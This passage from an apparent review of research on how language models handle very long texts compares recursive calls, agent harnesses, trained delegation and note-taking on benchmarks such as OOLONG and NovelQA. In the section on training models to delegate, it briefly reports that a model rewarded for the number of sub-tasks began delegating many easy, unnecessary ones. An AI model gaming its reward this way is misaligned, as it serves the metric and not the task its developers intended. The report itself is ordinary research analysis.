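|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden number | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's score of 0 is misleading because the model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required format. Its apparent gain from splitting may therefore come mostly from better formatting. Kimi's result is more informative, because it read these texts well in one call and lost almost 27 points when it worked through code. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the OOLONG differences between one level and two amount to less than two questions.

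In the logs, DeepSeek with two levels kept making new calls to check answers it already had, and once spent 12 minutes on a single comparison. It took 3.6 seconds on average to find the hidden number when given the whole text, 89 seconds with one level and 345 with two. In one case, when asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python code as its answer.

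### Giving each piece to an agent

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* goes a step further and gives each piece to a full agent, which can make plans, open files and run code of its own. The main agent writes a script that starts these agents in parallel and collects their results. The test used 199 synthetic OOLONG questions about texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with GPT-5 throughout:

| Method | Score |
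|---|---|
| Whole text in one call | 59.2% |
| Recursive language model | 64.4% |
| Coding agent (Codex) | 71.8% |
| Recursive agent harness | 81.4% |

The harness scored 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three scores come from *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026). According to the harness paper, coding agents fall short on this task because they classify entries by matching keywords instead of reading each one.

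The comparison with whole-text reading isn't quite fair, because the texts in the four longest of the 13 length groups don't fit in GPT-5's context window. The harness also used an extra call to put each answer in the required format, so some of its lead may come from formatting if the other methods had no such step. The paper also describes the recursive language model as unable to run code, which is odd because running code is central to Zhang and colleagues' design.

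Even with agents reading small pieces, scores fell on long texts. They were above 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, and between 53% and 80% beyond that. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which penalizes small errors in large counts. The paper also reports that the main agent sometimes answered without starting any other agents, mostly on longer texts, though elsewhere it says that every run started them. It doesn't report what the runs cost.

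### Training models to delegate

If models split texts badly on their own, training may help. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained an open model with 30 billion parameters to answer OOLONG's questions about *Critical Role* transcripts by passing chunks to copies of itself. The reward for each copy was

own success + 0.4 × share of its direct sub-tasks that succeeded

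An agent that answers correctly and delegates four sub-tasks, three of which succeed, gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The formula uses the share of sub-tasks that succeed, not the number, because when Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number in a crafting game, the model started delegating many easy, unnecessary sub-tasks.

The trained model scored 0.32 on the transcripts, compared with 0.20 for a version trained to work alone, but it took 14 times as long. Nearly all its successful runs used a single level of delegation, which suggests that one round of chunking is enough for this kind of task. But the version working alone was a weak baseline, because its window during training was too small for a transcript and it learned to search for text patterns instead of reading. GPT-5 mini had scored 0.35 in Bertsch and colleagues' tests by reading the transcripts whole.

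In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, to work as a recursive language model on eight benchmarks. Its average score was 30.5 when it read the whole text, 46.1 as an untrained recursive model and 58.5 after training. Excluding one benchmark whose text is far too long to read whole, the averages are about 35, 43 and 58. The untrained model passed text to other calls in only 43% of runs, and the trained model did so in 97%. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, scored lower as an untrained recursive model (15.3) than when it read the whole text (22.6).

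Much of how to split the text was decided before the trained model saw a test question. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples, worked out a suitable program, and created artificial practice tasks that the same program would solve. The results show that a 27-billion-parameter model can learn good ways to split familiar kinds of task, but they are weaker evidence that it would find a good way to split a novel.

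The same paper offers a possible solution to the problem with deeper recursion. The trained model attempted chains of four tasks, in which solving one task unlocked the next, and completed 55% of the chains in a single run. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the completion rate to 47%, but training the model to do so raised the rate to 78%.

### Taking notes and deleting the source

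A model can also manage its own reading without splitting the document between separate calls. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to search a document, read a chunk, write a note, and then delete the chunk from their own context. The model keeps its notes and repeats the cycle until it has enough to answer. This resembles incremental updating, but the model chooses which chunks to read and can return to one it has deleted.

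On questions about novels from the NovelQA benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter version got 84.2% right with a window of 32,000 tokens. The ordinary model got 77.9% with a window of 128,000. MemAgent, a model of the same size trained to update its notes after every chunk in order, got 78.9%. The comparison with MemAgent is the closest here to a direct one between a fixed procedure and one the model controls, and the model-controlled procedure scored about five points higher. But Liu and colleagues had trained their model mainly on questions about other novels from the same benchmark, which probably helped.

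The advantage over the ordinary 4- and 8-billion-parameter models was largest, at 24 and 25 points, when the evidence came more than 128,000 tokens into the book. That evidence was beyond the end of those models' context windows, so the gap is a poor measure of how well they read.

Training was essential. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model answered at most about 30% of the questions correctly, even with the same tools and detailed instructions, and the smaller models did worse. The models without this training often ran out of space because they didn't delete text in time. The trained models searched by keyword, so they missed evidence worded differently from the query.

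Liu and colleagues also took the search tool away, so the models had to go through the text and decide what to note. The 14-billion-parameter model found a single hidden sentence 95% of the time in a million tokens and 84% of the time in two million. The 4-billion-parameter model found it 54% and 32% of the time. The models were told exactly what to look for, unlike a model summarising a novel.

### Can code find what matters?

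Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program or another model can check. The question also determines what each call should return, which a request for a summary does not.

Code can reduce omissions caused by skipped chunks. A loop can send all 93 chunks of the example book to a model, and a reader can check the log to confirm that it did. Such a check would have exposed the shortcut in the counting run. However, the call that reads the forged letter may still leave it out of its notes. If the root model summarises each chunk and merges the summaries, it is doing hierarchical merging, with the same losses.

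The main advantage of letting the model decide how to split the text is that it can reread the source. This helps only if the model notices that something is missing, which is also true of Min and Song's gap search.

The benchmarks show even less about coherence, since a typical answer is a number, a name or a list. A recursive language model can build a long answer by joining the outputs of separate calls, without any call reading the whole result. That works for a list of user pairs, but a summary built this way could introduce Marta twice or not at all, unless the root model has another call revise the full draft.

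Thematic analysis has more steps that code can check. A program could confirm that every quotation appears in the transcripts, count how many of the 30 nurses mention a problem, and keep each nurse's remarks in order. Deciding whether Ruth's early refusal to use the software and her later helplessness without it belong to one theme still takes judgement.

Searches of recent papers found no 2026 test of such a system on book summaries or thematic analysis. In the 2026 studies of those tasks covered here, the researchers decided how to divide the text. Hicke and colleagues used only models with context windows of over 500,000 tokens so that each could read any of the novels whole. Markelius and colleagues chose the four batches of interviews themselves. The pipeline in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* cuts transcripts too long for the model into overlapping segments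 of 8,000 characters by default.

ExpertLongBench, one of the eight benchmarks used with Qwen3.8-27B, is the closest to a summary test. Its inputs are about 31,000 tokens long. The model scored 58.2 when it read the whole text and 53.1 as an untrained recursive model, so letting it decide how to split the text made it slightly worse. The recursive model scored 71.2 after training, but that training included practice tasks designed for this benchmark, which the model reading the whole text did not get.
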